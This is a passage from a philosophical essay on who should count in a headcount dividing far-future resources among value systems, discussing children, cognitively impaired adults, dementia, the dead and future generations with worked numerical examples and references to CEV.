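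The unit may not represent the child at all, because under this rule the only facts about her that affect where it goes are that she exists and who her parents are. Her unit would go to A whether she was a week old or a sixteen-year-old who had publicly left her parents' religion. In that respect the rule gives her parents extra weight.

Parents can represent a child's interests better in an election than in a headcount. They can often see which party would improve their child's school, and they can vote for it even if they would personally prefer lower taxes. In a headcount, they must decide what distant galaxies should be used for, and a child's present interests are so little help with that decision that parents have almost nothing to consult except their own views.

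The rule is still practical because many children grow up to share their parents' values. If a fifth of A's children will move to C and nobody else will change, the parents' view is right for 1.72 billion of the 2 billion children, or 86%. Used this way, the rule is a simple forecast, and the sixteen-year-old who has left the religion should be able to correct it. It also doesn't require guessing who will convert, so the resulting shares of 55%, 8.75% and 36.25% are a convenient baseline for a count of all living humans.

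#### A forecast of the adult view

A more ambitious forecast would use surveys to estimate how many children leave their parents' value systems. It would not have to identify which children leave, because only the totals affect the shares. In the example, if a fifth of A's 1.4 billion children (280 million) move to C, A has 4.12 billion people, or 51.5%, and C has 3.18 billion, or 39.75%.

Whether counting children helps A depends on how many are forecast to leave or join it. If two-sevenths of A's children left, A would have 4 billion of the 8 billion heads, the same 50% that it has among adults. If more left, A would do better with children excluded, even though it has more of them. Conversions to A would also count. To offset the loss of 280 million children, 56% of C's children would have to convert to A.

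Holders of A could fairly complain that they have lost 35 of a thousand equally rich galaxies because of conversions that have not happened. They might also ask why forecasters predict only children's future views, since a woman of twenty-five may leave A as well. The best answer is that she can state her view today and a baby can't. But the forecasters still have to decide whether to predict the baby's view at eighteen, forty or seventy, and those views may differ.

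#### Holding the share

The last rule needs no forecast. The adults divide 75% of the resources now, and the remaining 25% stays in reserve until the children are old enough to state their views. If all of them survive and a fifth of A's children have by then moved to C, the final shares are 51.5%, 8.75% and 39.75%, the same as an accurate forecast would have given. If a forecast would have been wrong, the reserve is still divided according to the children's actual views.

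Wasserman and McMahan doubt that a promise of later participation can satisfy a right to participate now. Nobody would accept making thirty-year-olds wait until fifty to vote. The objection is a good one for elections, because laws passed during the wait bind people who had no say in them. It is weaker against a reserve of galaxies, since a child who waits eighteen years still directs the same amount as an adult. But it is strong again if the adults use those years to write permanent rules for everyone, including the owners of the reserve.

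Some children will die before adulthood, and some will never be able to form a view. If the unused part of the reserve is divided among the value systems in proportion to their other support, the effect is the same as leaving those children out. Movements would also have an incentive to compete for the young, because a quarter of all resources would be at stake. They already do this, and under the parents' rule they would have an incentive to encourage their members to have more children before the count.

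Holding the child's share until she grows up is the best of the four rules for resources that don't have to be used soon, because she can then speak for herself and no one has to predict what she will say. Distant galaxies are one such resource, since reaching any of them would take far longer than a childhood. For nearby resources that people need sooner, it may be necessary to rely on the parents' view or a good forecast of the child's.

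### Votes by surrogates

Some adults have never been able to form a view and never will, so waiting does not help them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in 2009 that equal respect requires giving these adults a vote and having someone else cast it for them.

Khorasanee and Carter explain in *Supported Voting* that Nussbaum distinguishes three groups. Some people could vote if stigma and poor facilities did not prevent them. Others have clear views but can communicate them only to a few people they trust. A third group can't form or communicate a coherent view on their own. Nussbaum proposes that a guardian vote in their interests, as guardians already act in matters of property and contract.

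A headcount can easily include someone who communicates only with her sister. The sister reports that person's views, and the report counts as the person's own statement. The dispute is about people who have no view to report.

The first of Wasserman and McMahan's two objections to surrogate votes for radically limited adults is that the case for them is applied inconsistently. If the purpose is to protect interests, wolves could benefit from surrogates too, for example to vote against a politician who supports shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum appeals to human dignity to explain the difference, but Wasserman and McMahan think the phrase is only a placeholder for an argument. Infants also have dignity if all humans do, yet no country appoints surrogates to vote for them. An ordinary twelve-year-old seems to have a stronger claim than a radically limited adult, because she understands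 more and will become a full moral agent.

They also object that a surrogate can't do what Nussbaum wants. Casting a vote expresses a decision, and a radically limited person has made no decision for the surrogate to carry out. The surrogate may protect her interests very well, but the choice is his. An ordinary voter is also free to vote foolishly, while a surrogate who did so would be failing in his duty to the person he represents.

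Nussbaum argues that any reason for excluding citizens with cognitive impairments from voting would also exclude people who defer to others or know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan reply that those people vote badly, while someone with radical cognitive limitations cannot vote at all. Their reply seems right about the act of voting, but it leaves open whether such a person should be on the electoral roll.

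Khorasanee and Carter share Nussbaum's aim but think her proposal gives guardians too much freedom. One guardian might vote for more spending on disability services, another for tax cuts that he expects to benefit everyone, and a third against a generous party because he doubts it can manage the money. All of them could sincerely claim to be serving the interests of the person they represent. A less scrupulous guardian could cast that person's vote, as well as his own, for his own interests.

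They propose instead an aide who works with the impaired person to build a political choice out of what she already cares about, such as music or kindness to animals. The aide explains, asks questions or argues with her, depending on her abilities. He should not be her carer, and somebody should regularly check his work.

Wasserman and McMahan compared the result of such collaboration to a suit, which is the tailor's work no matter how well it fits the customer. Khorasanee and Carter accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion from it, because the customer still chooses the fabric and the buttons.

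Their model works better for elections than for counting views about the far future. Kindness to animals is at most weak evidence for B, because someone can be gentle with the family dog without wanting galaxies devoted to the welfare of all sentient beings. A love of music isn't evidence for any particular view. Preferences also conflict, and someone has to decide which should prevail. A person who likes parks might still vote to fund a community centre because other people need it more, and an observer who knew only that she likes parks could not have predicted that vote.

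If a person has never been able to form a view, her aide would be choosing the view as well as helping to express it. The count should list that person but leave her unit blank.

### The vote as a mark of equal status

Linda Barclay, a philosopher at Monash University, supports votes for everyone, but in *Cognitive Impairment and the Right to Vote* (2013) she warns that many of the usual arguments invite insulting comparisons between disabled people and animals, rest on implausible factual claims, or tie the cause to others that will never win wide support. The wolves are an example of the first problem. Her own argument is a simple comparison of costs and benefits.

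In 2018 she added that each person should mark the ballot alone, though everyone should have the vote, accessible information and plenty of chances to ask questions. A headcount with blank units comes close to this position, but it could still accept the sister's report of a view that someone else really holds.

International law has moved towards including everyone. Article 29 of the UN disability convention, as reproduced in ESCWA's *Article 29 Participation in political and public life*, requires states to ensure that people with disabilities can take part in politics "on an equal basis with others", including by voting. The UN committee that monitors the convention holds that a person's decision-making ability can never justify taking away her vote, according to a collection of election standards from the Carter Center.

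The committee applied this view to Hungary in 2013. According to e-include's *Right to vote*, the committee ruled out even restrictions based on an individual assessment of capacity, while the European Court of Human Rights reached a narrower conclusion. López-Guerra objects to blanket exclusions, but his condition would still be hard to reconcile with the committee's reading.

The European Union's rights agency, FRA, reports that several member states have removed voting restrictions based on legal capacity. But in 13 of the 33 European countries that Volleberg and Olsson (2025) survey in *Inclusion Indicators 2025*, people with intellectual disabilities may lose the vote when they lose their legal capacity, according to Accessibilitas' *A report exposes serious barriers to respecting the rights of persons* (2025).

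The effect on the division of resources would be small. Suppose people with lifelong impairments who hold no view make up 1% of the enlarged count. By the formula for a new class, adding them moves a value system's share by 1% of the difference between the class's support for it and the existing support. That difference is at most 100 percentage points, so no choice of surrogates could move any share by more than one point.

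Such a class would add about 81 million members to the 8 billion people in the example society. If every guardian chose B because they thought its holders cared most about the helpless, B's share would rise from 8.75% to 9.66%, while A's would fall from 55% to 54.45% and C's from 36.25% to 35.89%. B would gain about nine galaxies in a thousand, increasing its share by about a tenth. Its holders would notice the gain, but the biased capacity test described above moved A's share by more.

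A test to exclude this group could therefore distort the shares more than counting the whole group with badly chosen surrogates would. Barclay's cost-benefit approach works well here, because including everyone avoids the test and has very little downside.

The remaining dispute is mostly about equal status. Barclay (2023), in *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality*, argues that people with cognitive disabilities are treated unjustly more because of their inferior social position than because of philosophers' theories of their moral status. Khorasanee and Carter distinguish the practical value of a vote, which is close to nothing for any one voter, from what granting someone the right to vote communicates about their standing as an equal.

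Wasserman and McMahan's point about children challenges this view. If a country can fully respect infants without giving them votes, it seems that it could respect impaired adults in the same way. But everyone is a child at first, and nearly everyone later joins the roll. An adult whom the state leaves off for life, while it lists all of her contemporaries, has better reason than a child does to take the omission as a judgement about her. Listing her with a blank unit answers that complaint at least in part and leaves the shares unchanged.

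### Earlier and present values in dementia

Someone who develops dementia at seventy has usually had decades to form a view. It is hard to decide whether that view still counts as hers when she can no longer explain it or seems to want something else.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier values should keep their authority after she loses competence. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether it goes well by a person's own convictions. He thought someone can have critical interests that she no longer remembers, so a decision she made about her later care while competent should stand, even if she now seems content and would be happier if others ignored it.

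Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that this gives too much power to a person who could not know what her later life would be like. Many people also take life more or less as it comes and care less about its overall shape than Dworkin supposes. She thought doctors and courts should give priority to the patient in front of them, who can still feel pleasure, fear and pain.

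Suppose a woman lived by A for sixty years and now has advanced dementia. She no longer responds to prayers, but she enjoys company and sunshine. Dworkin's reasoning would leave her unit with A. Dresser's gives her carers good reason to stop taking her to services if they distress her, but it gives no reason to assign her unit to another value system, because enjoying sunshine is compatible with A, B and C. Dresser has the better case about daily care, which affects the patient's comfort. Dresser's argument is much weaker in the headcount, because the division of distant galaxies doesn't affect how the woman feels now, so the woman's unit should stay with A.

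Milder dementia calls for more caution. Khorasanee and Carter describe people with Alzheimer's disease who express strong values clearly but cannot remember the candidates or their policies for long. An aide can keep reminding them of the facts and give them repeated chances to respond. If the woman in the example had been at this stage and said over several months that she no longer believed in her religion and cared most about individual freedom, her unit should have moved to C. People without dementia also change their minds, and they are not held to their earlier beliefs.

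A workable rule is to use the last view she formed while she could still understand the question. Relatives may disagree about when that was, and a sudden change under one carer's influence would need checking. The rule also lets a view keep counting after its holder can no longer revise it. If her unit can stay with A through ten years of advanced dementia, her grandchildren may reasonably ask why it should disappear when she dies.

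## The dead

Suppose the woman with dementia dies the day before the count. For ten years her unit stayed with A even though she could not explain or revise her view, and in death she still cannot do either. Anyone who now removes her from the list needs to identify some other difference that death makes.

The case for counting the dead is that people care about what happens after they die, such as whether their children prosper or their religion survives. A division of the future can advance or defeat these interests. Under the all-affected principle, this gives the dead a claim to a say. Bengtson (2020) draws this conclusion about democracy in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, arguing that a decision can harm the dead or affect them legally, that either effect is enough for a claim to inclusion, and that institutions might be able to give them votes. Wills are one example of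 a legal effect, but they don't cover distant galaxies, so in a division of the future the argument depends mainly on harm.

### Can anything harm the dead?

The answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, points out that if only pleasure and pain matter, nothing can harm someone who no longer feels anything. If it is also bad for people when their desires go unfulfilled, a man who wanted to be cremated is harmed when his family buries him. The puzzle of how the dead can be harmed arises only if death ends a person's existence. Many holders of A would deny that it does, and might think that their ancestors still have opinions, though nobody could collect them.

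The philosopher Joel Feinberg used harms that people never notice to argue that people can also be harmed after death. Suppose someone spreads lies about a man among people whose good opinion he values, and he never finds out or suffers any consequence. Feinberg thought the lies still damage the man's interest in a good reputation. If they can harm him without his noticing while he is alive, it is hard to see why he would have to notice them to be harmed after death.

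Ernest Partridge rejected this in 1981. *The interests of the dead* quotes him as writing, "Nothing happens to the dead." He argued that an interest needs someone to have it, and that no later event can alter any moment of a completed life. According to Heathwood, Partridge also denied that living people suffer harm from things that never affect their experience. That makes his position consistent, but it commits him to saying that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers no misfortune as long as he never feels the effects.

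Feinberg first answered the problem of the missing victim by saying that interests themselves are harmed. He gave this up in 1984 because it made each interest sound like a little person. He then adopted a view that George Pitcher defended the same year, on which the victim is the living person who once had the interest. Heathwood uses an example to explain why this does not require causes to work backwards in time. Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, she makes it true that today's cigarette was not her last, without changing anything in the past. In the same way, Zed's burial makes it true that the living Zed had a wish that would fail.

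Pitcher's account identifies the victim that Partridge found missing, but it does not show that a failed wish is a harm. Pitcher roughly defines harming people as bringing about something contrary to their interests. Walter Ott objects, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, that this definition would make it impossible to grade students fairly without harming some of them. The objection matters for a headcount because every possible division of the galaxies goes against somebody's interests.

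In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) argues that posthumous harm is impossible. He imagines Rosa, who lived a hundred contented years and had one weak wish about what happened after her death, that people would say only good things about her. Her neighbours found a cult that denounces her daily for thousands of years. If each denunciation harms her slightly, the harms eventually outweigh her happiness and make her life not worth living, which Kultgen thinks is absurd. Defenders of posthumous harm could reply that a single wish can fail only once, but Kultgen disputes this.

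The problem grows with the size of the future. A Bronze Age farmer who wanted everyone to keep the old rites would suffer a new harm from each unbeliever in each galaxy, for as long as people live there. Anyone who counts the dead because of such harms has to explain why they do not outweigh everything the living can feel. Aristotle thought that events after death affect us much less than similar events during our lives. That would keep the harms small, but it would also undermine the case for counting each dead person as a full unit.

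### Wishes that nobody holds any longer

Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son deciding to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to go when he turns fifty, his childhood wish seems to give nobody a reason to put him on the ride. Derek Parfit likewise held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this appears to imply that events after our death cannot harm us, since the dead have only past desires. But Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, argues that this inference relies on an ambiguity and that Parfit's claim does not commit him to the conclusion.

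Heathwood doubts that we can separate the two cases just by saying that the boy changed his mind, while Zed merely died. If the boy had lost his wish through a blow to the head, we could still ignore it on his fiftieth birthday. However, the man of fifty has present wishes about how to spend the day that can replace the old one, whereas Zed has none.

A second possibility is that frustrating an old wish does harm, but the harm no longer matters to anyone deciding what to do. Parfit describes a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow, and who will remember neither. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over. If the harm to Zed also lies in the past, it may not affect how his family should act now. It is less clear that people should discount a failed wish as readily as a past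 pain, or that other people should share the patient's bias.

Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* makes the best case for giving weight to past wishes. Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice spends her whole life wanting a wall to be yellow, while Bob spends his first hour wanting it to be blue and his second wanting it to be green. Someone must paint the wall long after both are dead, and only their desires matter. Bostrom argues for yellow, because it would satisfy Alice completely, whereas blue or green would only half satisfy Bob. He also rejects counting only each person's most recent desire, because a traveller could then escape her obligations by flying fast enough. In relativity theory, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which events are past.

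The example assumes that satisfying desires matters ethically even when nobody experiences the result, which Partridge would reject. It also supports a different tally from a headcount, which would count each person equally. Bostrom makes a desire's weight proportional to how long someone has held it, so a woman who lived by A for sixty years would count for more than a man who lived by it for twenty.

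Preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy preferences, have found no easy way to treat past preferences. Bykvist (2003) takes up the problem in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*, and Rønnow-Rasmussen argues in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* that each of three general positions open to preference utilitarians creates new difficulties. The LessWrong post *Whether to care about the desires of the dead* suggests that the dispute is partly about words. One consistent concept of fulfilment requires the person to be alive when the wished-for event happens, and another does not, so people have to choose between them on ethical grounds.

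### Wishes about other people's lives

Even if some past wishes count, a wish about distant galaxies may not. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who has a disease that is probably fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. It is implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit recommends counting only desires about one's own life.

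Zed's wish for cremation passes this test because it is about his own remains. A dead woman's wish that people in another galaxy should pray as she did is closer to Parfit's wish for the stranger. Another test counts aims, meaning things a person acted to bring about. A missionary who spent forty years spreading A would pass it, but a villager who prayed as his neighbours did and never thought about the wider world probably would not. Either test includes far fewer of the dead than the all-affected principle seemed to include.

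Most of the dead had no wishes about galaxies, because astronomers established only in the 1920s that other galaxies exist. A defender might say that these people had latent desires, which they would have recognised if asked. Bostrom leans towards giving latent desires no weight. His example is his own wish to give everyone in the world a chocolate mousse, which he had never consciously felt until he began writing the paragraph about it.

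These restrictions also weaken the claims of the living. If only self-regarding interests count, a living person who holds A has almost as little claim over another galaxy as her dead great-grandmother does. But there are other reasons to count the living, such as their power to wreck a settlement and the fact that it will bind them. They can also change their minds when they learn something new.

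### A grave, a promise and a galaxy

Most people think they should respect at least some wishes of the dead. Bostrom describes Simbad, a sailor who had always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, while still fully competent, he decides he would rather lie beside his wife in the churchyard. He tells one person, who promises him nothing and later has to arrange the funeral. Burying him in the churchyard seems right, even though he wanted the sea for far longer. Bostrom suggests that whoever arranges the funeral should perhaps act as an executor of Simbad's last wishes, respectfully completing what he was doing when he died, rather than as a ruler calculating how to satisfy as many of his desires as possible.

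According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher thought that someone who promises to do something after your death and then fails to do it has wronged you. Even Partridge accepted that people can wrong the dead, although he denied that they can harm them.

Neither duty supports a permanent share of the future. Simbad's wish concerns his own body, and the person in charge can fulfil it in an afternoon with little burden on anyone else. A share of the galaxies concerns other people's lives, takes resources from rival claimants and may last for billions of years. The duty to keep a promise falls on whoever made it, and nobody promised the dead a share. If a government had persuaded soldiers to die for it by promising their cause a tenth of the galaxies, it would owe that cause something, but only because of the promise, so the argument would not help soldiers who died without one.

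Heathwood lists several explanations of why burying Zed would be wrong even if it did not harm him. It might violate his rights, break a promise or use his property without his consent. These explanations work well for graves and wills. The nearest thing to a permanent share is an endowment, such as a monastery whose trustees follow the founder's instructions for centuries. But the founder owned what she gave away, while a unit for every dead person would give away galaxies that none of them ever owned.

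Living people do not own the galaxies either, but unlike the dead, they need some rule for sharing them and can revise that rule if it turns out badly.

### Leo Szilard cannot complain

Yudkowsky leaves the dead out of CEV, but Arbital gives two reasons to include them. Some of them contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on machines more intelligent than people. Their extrapolated wishes are also less likely to be alien than those of other mammals or of minds elsewhere in the universe.

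Counting only the living is simpler, however, and CEV can add the dead later if a supermajority of extrapolated wishes favours it. Arbital notes that, until then, dead people such as Leo Szilard won't return to object.

Szilard's silence makes it safe to exclude him but has little bearing on whether excluding him is fair. A lawyer who robs a client in a coma will hear no complaint from her, and most people would think the theft worse for that reason. Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who cannot protest either. It also appeals to fairness when it defends its safeguard against ruthless wishes, arguing that people with such wishes would have no grounds for rebuking the designers. Any grounds Szilard had would remain even though he cannot voice them.

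A better reason is the one Arbital gives for including infants, which is that they will be present in the future. A bad settlement could imprison a child or leave her poor, but it can't do either to Szilard. This reason is weaker for galaxies that no one alive today will reach, but people alive today will at least have to live beside those who receive the galaxies.

The living may also honour the dead from their own shares. In the example society, with children counted under their parents' view, A receives 550 of a thousand equally rich galaxies, and its holders can run all of them as their ancestors would have wished. Anyone in B or C who admires a dead thinker can do the same on a smaller scale. If the dead were counted too, causes with living heirs would receive resources twice, through both the heirs and the ancestors.

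Dead people whose causes have no living supporters would depend on the generosity of strangers. A follower of a forgotten religion would probably receive nothing. The reply is weaker for a headcount, which could not correct such an omission as CEV could. It still answers much of the objection, because people would still be free to remember the dead without counting them.

### How many people have died

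The usual figure comes from the Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington. The latest edition of its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (November 2022) estimates that 117 billion people have been born since 190,000 BCE. About 8 billion of them were alive in 2022, so about 109 billion had died. The World Economic Forum's *This is how many humans have ever existed, according to researchers* (2022) also gives 109 billion.

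The method needs a starting date, population sizes for a series of later dates, and a birth rate for each period between them. The demographers assume a constant growth rate within each period. From 8000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, they estimate that the population grew from 5 million to 300 million, which gives an average of about 72 million. They assume 80 births a year for every thousand people. Over 8,000 years that makes 46 billion births, nearly 40% of everyone ever born.

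Almost no records exist to check these inputs. An earlier Population Reference Bureau edition estimated 108 billion births, counting from about 50,000 years ago. Kaneda and Haub (2021) moved the start back to 190,000 BCE, which added about 8 billion. The bureau thinks its total may still be somewhat too low, since populations that rose and fell sharply could have had a higher average size than steady growth implies. A Scientific American article of the same name reports similar results from a second method, but both methods use the same data, so their agreement does not show that the data are right.

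The birth rate is the weakest input. In a population of constant size, 80 births per thousand people implies a life expectancy of 12.5 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) objects that no documented population has sustained a life expectancy that low. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years. The article assumes 24 years for farming populations, or about 42 births per thousand, which by itself would cut the 46 billion births before 1 CE to about 24 billion. It estimates that 66 billion people have ever been born, with a range of about 54 to 83 billion. The estimate is self-published, and its population figures before 10,000 BCE are largely AI-generated guesses. But only 2.9 billion of those births fall in that period, so even large errors there would not bring the total close to 117 billion.

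### How the dead change the shares

The example society has 110 billion dead, of whom 99 billion (90%) held A, 1.1 billion (1%) held B and 9.9 billion (9%) held C. Adding the 8 billion living brings the total to 118 billion people, with 103.4 billion for A, 1.8 billion for B and 12.8 billion for C.

| Who is counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living adults | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| All living people, children under their parents' view | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% |
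| All living people and all the dead | 87.6% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| Living adults and the dead who reached 15 | 86.1% | 1.9% | 12.0% |

The last row leaves out children on both sides and assumes that half the dead reached 15. That share may be too high, since Random Lives reports that perhaps half of all children died before they were five. If only a third of the dead reached 15, A would still receive 84.4%.

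The disputed total makes just as little difference. If 66 billion people have ever lived and 58 billion of them are dead, A receives 85.8%, B 1.9% and C 12.3%. Under any estimate, the dead outnumber the living so heavily that the shares come close to the proportions assumed for the dead. The result is therefore more open to challenge over the 90%, which is an assumption, than over the number of births.

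Living people, presumably those with the same value system, would have to run the galaxies allotted to the dead. A's 4.4 billion living members would direct 876 of a thousand galaxies, and B's 0.7 billion would direct 15. Per living member, A would control about nine times as many galaxies as B. B's members could reasonably say that A's members had received extra votes for having many ancestors.

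One practical advantage of counting the dead is that no movement can add to their number by having children or making copies. Movements could still compete to claim them, and much would depend on the historians who decided which claims to accept.

### Ascribing views to the dead

The woman who died the day before the count is an easy case. If she registered her view while she understood the question, officials could honour it, as some American states count postal votes from people who die before election day. This would require only a short registration period and would not include her ancestors, who registered nothing.

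Almost all of the 110 billion dead left no record of their views. Suppose that one in a thousand left enough evidence, and that these 110 million people were divided like the rest. Counting only them would raise A from 55% to just 55.5%. They would also be a poor sample, because for most of history the people who left writings were disproportionately rich, male and educated. Counting all 110 billion would require guessing the views of whole populations.

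Children who died in infancy never formed a view, and nobody can hold their units until they grow up. Their parents' view is the only one available, but it is a worse guide than it is for living children because these children will never have adult views for it to predict. The count could list them and leave their units blank, as it does for living people who never form a view.

Many adults held views that match no present value system. A's holders want an inherited religious way of life to continue, but a farmer who made offerings to a river god wanted his own rites to continue and might have been horrified by theirs. Suppose only a third of the 99 billion people assigned to A would have recognised it as theirs. If the other 66 billion units stay blank, A receives 71.9%, B 3.5% and C 24.6%. If extinct value systems, which nobody alive practises or fully understands, receive their own shares,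 they get 55.9% of all resources and A falls to 31.7%.

The dead also lacked facts that might have changed their minds. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky answers that they should have asked it to work out what they would want if they knew more. Bostrom makes a similar point about Simbad, who may always have wanted a fitting end to his life and only later realised that this meant the churchyard. The farmer may have made offerings because he cared about his harvest and believed that the god controlled the floods. If he had known what we now know about rivers, he might have kept the rites for their own sake or dropped them.

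If 38.5 billion of A's 99 billion dead, or 39%, would have moved to B or C with better information, A's share would return to the 55% it has among the living. If all of them would have moved, it would fall to 3.7%. A headcount uses the views living people state, however little they know, so correcting only the dead would treat the two groups differently. But correcting nobody would let beliefs about river gods decide how galaxies are used. Living people can learn the facts and then answer for themselves, whereas the answers of the dead would have to be forecast. Whoever chose the forecast could set A's share almost anywhere between 3.7% and 87.6%, and no evidence could show that the choice was wrong. This is a stronger reason than Szilard's silence to leave out the units of the dead.

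## Future generations

The main reasons for leaving out the dead don't apply to people not yet born. A settlement will shape the lives of those who grow up in the galaxies it assigns, and forecasts of their views, unlike guesses about a Bronze Age farmer's, will eventually prove right or wrong.

### The case for counting them

Future people have to live with the division but cannot object while others are making it. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, describes ordinary elections as having a "presentist bias", because only people who already exist can vote, while later generations bear many of the burdens. His example is climate change.

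Baum warns that an AI system that gave standing only to the present generation could cause an extreme injustice between generations. The living might use up irreplaceable resources and leave their successors to cope. Parents give their children some protection, but he expects people to care much less about those who will live centuries from now. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which gives it no weight at all. Baum attributes much of the spread to differences in how researchers measured the rates, so the studies don't settle how much the living care about the future and give little assurance that they care enough.

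On the other side, Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 called it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. That view is reasonable for a government whose membership keeps changing, since each generation can revise the laws, but less reasonable for a one-time division, because later members would find the galaxies already assigned.

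### How many future people there could be

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. To support this, it estimates how many people will live in that future, using scenarios from Newberry, who multiplies the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives it could support in each. His figures without digital minds are as follows.

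| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| The solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| The Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

The first row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might. Digital minds would raise the largest figure to 10⁴⁵.

Greaves and MacAskill calculate the expected number of future lives by weighting each scenario by its probability. The largest scenarios dominate the result even if they are very unlikely. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as a minimum. For readers who distrust speculative scenarios, they also offer a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, in which space settlement and digital minds have zero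 probability.

The restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future people is an odd basis for dividing galaxies, because it assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. But even that many people would outnumber the 8 billion people alive today by 12,500 to one.

### People who may never exist

Most future people will exist only if certain things happen first. Tännsjö distinguishes three kinds of future people in relation to a decision. Necessary people will exist whatever is decided. Actual people will in fact exist, because of the decisions that we and our successors make. Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had been different. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, similarly separates people who will exist regardless of a choice from those who will exist only if someone makes that choice.

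Giving standing to merely possible people leads to strange results. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. He asks whether this would be bad. Suppose that 100 billion more people would otherwise have been born, and that the 8 billion living must still count them. Dividing resources by headcount would then assign 93% to people who are never born, on behalf of views that none of them will ever hold.

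One may think it would be a tragedy if history ended this way and still deny that the missing people had a claim to galaxies. Jan Narveson's slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, is that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Pummer (2024) defends a related view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, that the suffering a new life would contain can require us not to create it, while the happiness it would contain permits us to create it but never requires us to. On this view, concern for possible people is mainly a reason not to create miserable lives, and a settlement could meet that concern by setting minimum standards for every galaxy.

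Tännsjö describes a choice between two policies, made by representatives of possible people. One policy would lead to ten billion very happy people, and the other to eleven billion different people with lives barely worth living. If the representatives speak only for whoever ends up existing, they will approve either policy, because each population is glad to exist. If all the possible people have representatives, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion. Weighting votes by how much each person stands to gain from existing would reverse this result, but it would also favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives. A headcount could not use these weights anyway, because it counts everyone equally.

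People who will actually exist therefore have a much more plausible claim to be counted, but how the future is divided partly determines who they will be.

### The non-identity problem

A person develops from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her parents had conceived even a few seconds later, they would very probably have had a different child. Major policies change whom people marry and when they have children, and the differences spread with each generation. In a passage Tännsjö quotes, Parfit suggests that if a community chose between two economic policies, then after three centuries nobody living there would have been born had it chosen the other policy.

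In Parfit's best-known example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. If the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born. As long as the later people have lives worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off, so it is hard to say whom it has harmed. Parfit still thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must count against the choice.

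The same reasoning may undermine future people's claim to be counted. Suppose the living give every galaxy to A, and a woman born 400 years later, who holds C, complains that nobody took account of her. If the living had counted C's future adherents, she would never have been born, so the division has not made her worse off. If being affected means being made worse off, the all-affected principle gives her no claim. Tännsjö welcomes this conclusion because the principle would otherwise require the participation of people who cannot take part.

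People who heard Tännsjö's argument objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share certain interests, such as the safe disposal of nuclear waste. He replies that each of them, if her life is worth living, should be glad of the policy that produced both her and the waste. He agrees that careless disposal is wrong, but thinks this cannot be because it wrongs anyone in particular.

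His argument works only if the terms of the division influence who is conceived. Suppose officials lock the terms in a vault and nobody reads them for 400 years. Terms that nobody knows can hardly change who marries whom, so practically the same people would exist when the vault opens, whatever the terms were. The officials' choice of terms could therefore make those people better or worse off. Tännsjö accepts a similar, smaller case in which someone hides a can of poisoned food and kills the person who finds it generations later. If future people have a claim to be counted in a sealed division, it is hard to believe that they lose that claim when the officials publish the terms.

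Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe two other replies. One is that we owe it to people not to bring them into existence below a decent minimum or in conditions that will violate their rights. The other is that we can owe duties to whoever will occupy a certain position, as a builder owes a school's future pupils a safe roof before anyone knows who they will be. Both are good reasons to protect future people, but neither shows that the living owe each of them a unit in a tally of values. A woman who holds C could have a decent and secure life in a galaxy run by people who hold A.

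The principle that everyone bound by a decision should have a say does better here, because a rule can bind someone without making her worse off. Barrett and Schmidt report Ludvig Beckman's objection that the living can't rule over future people, who are free to repeal any law they inherit. That objection is fair for a tax law but much weaker for a division of galaxies, because once A's holders have settled 550 of them, repeal would mean taking away their homes.

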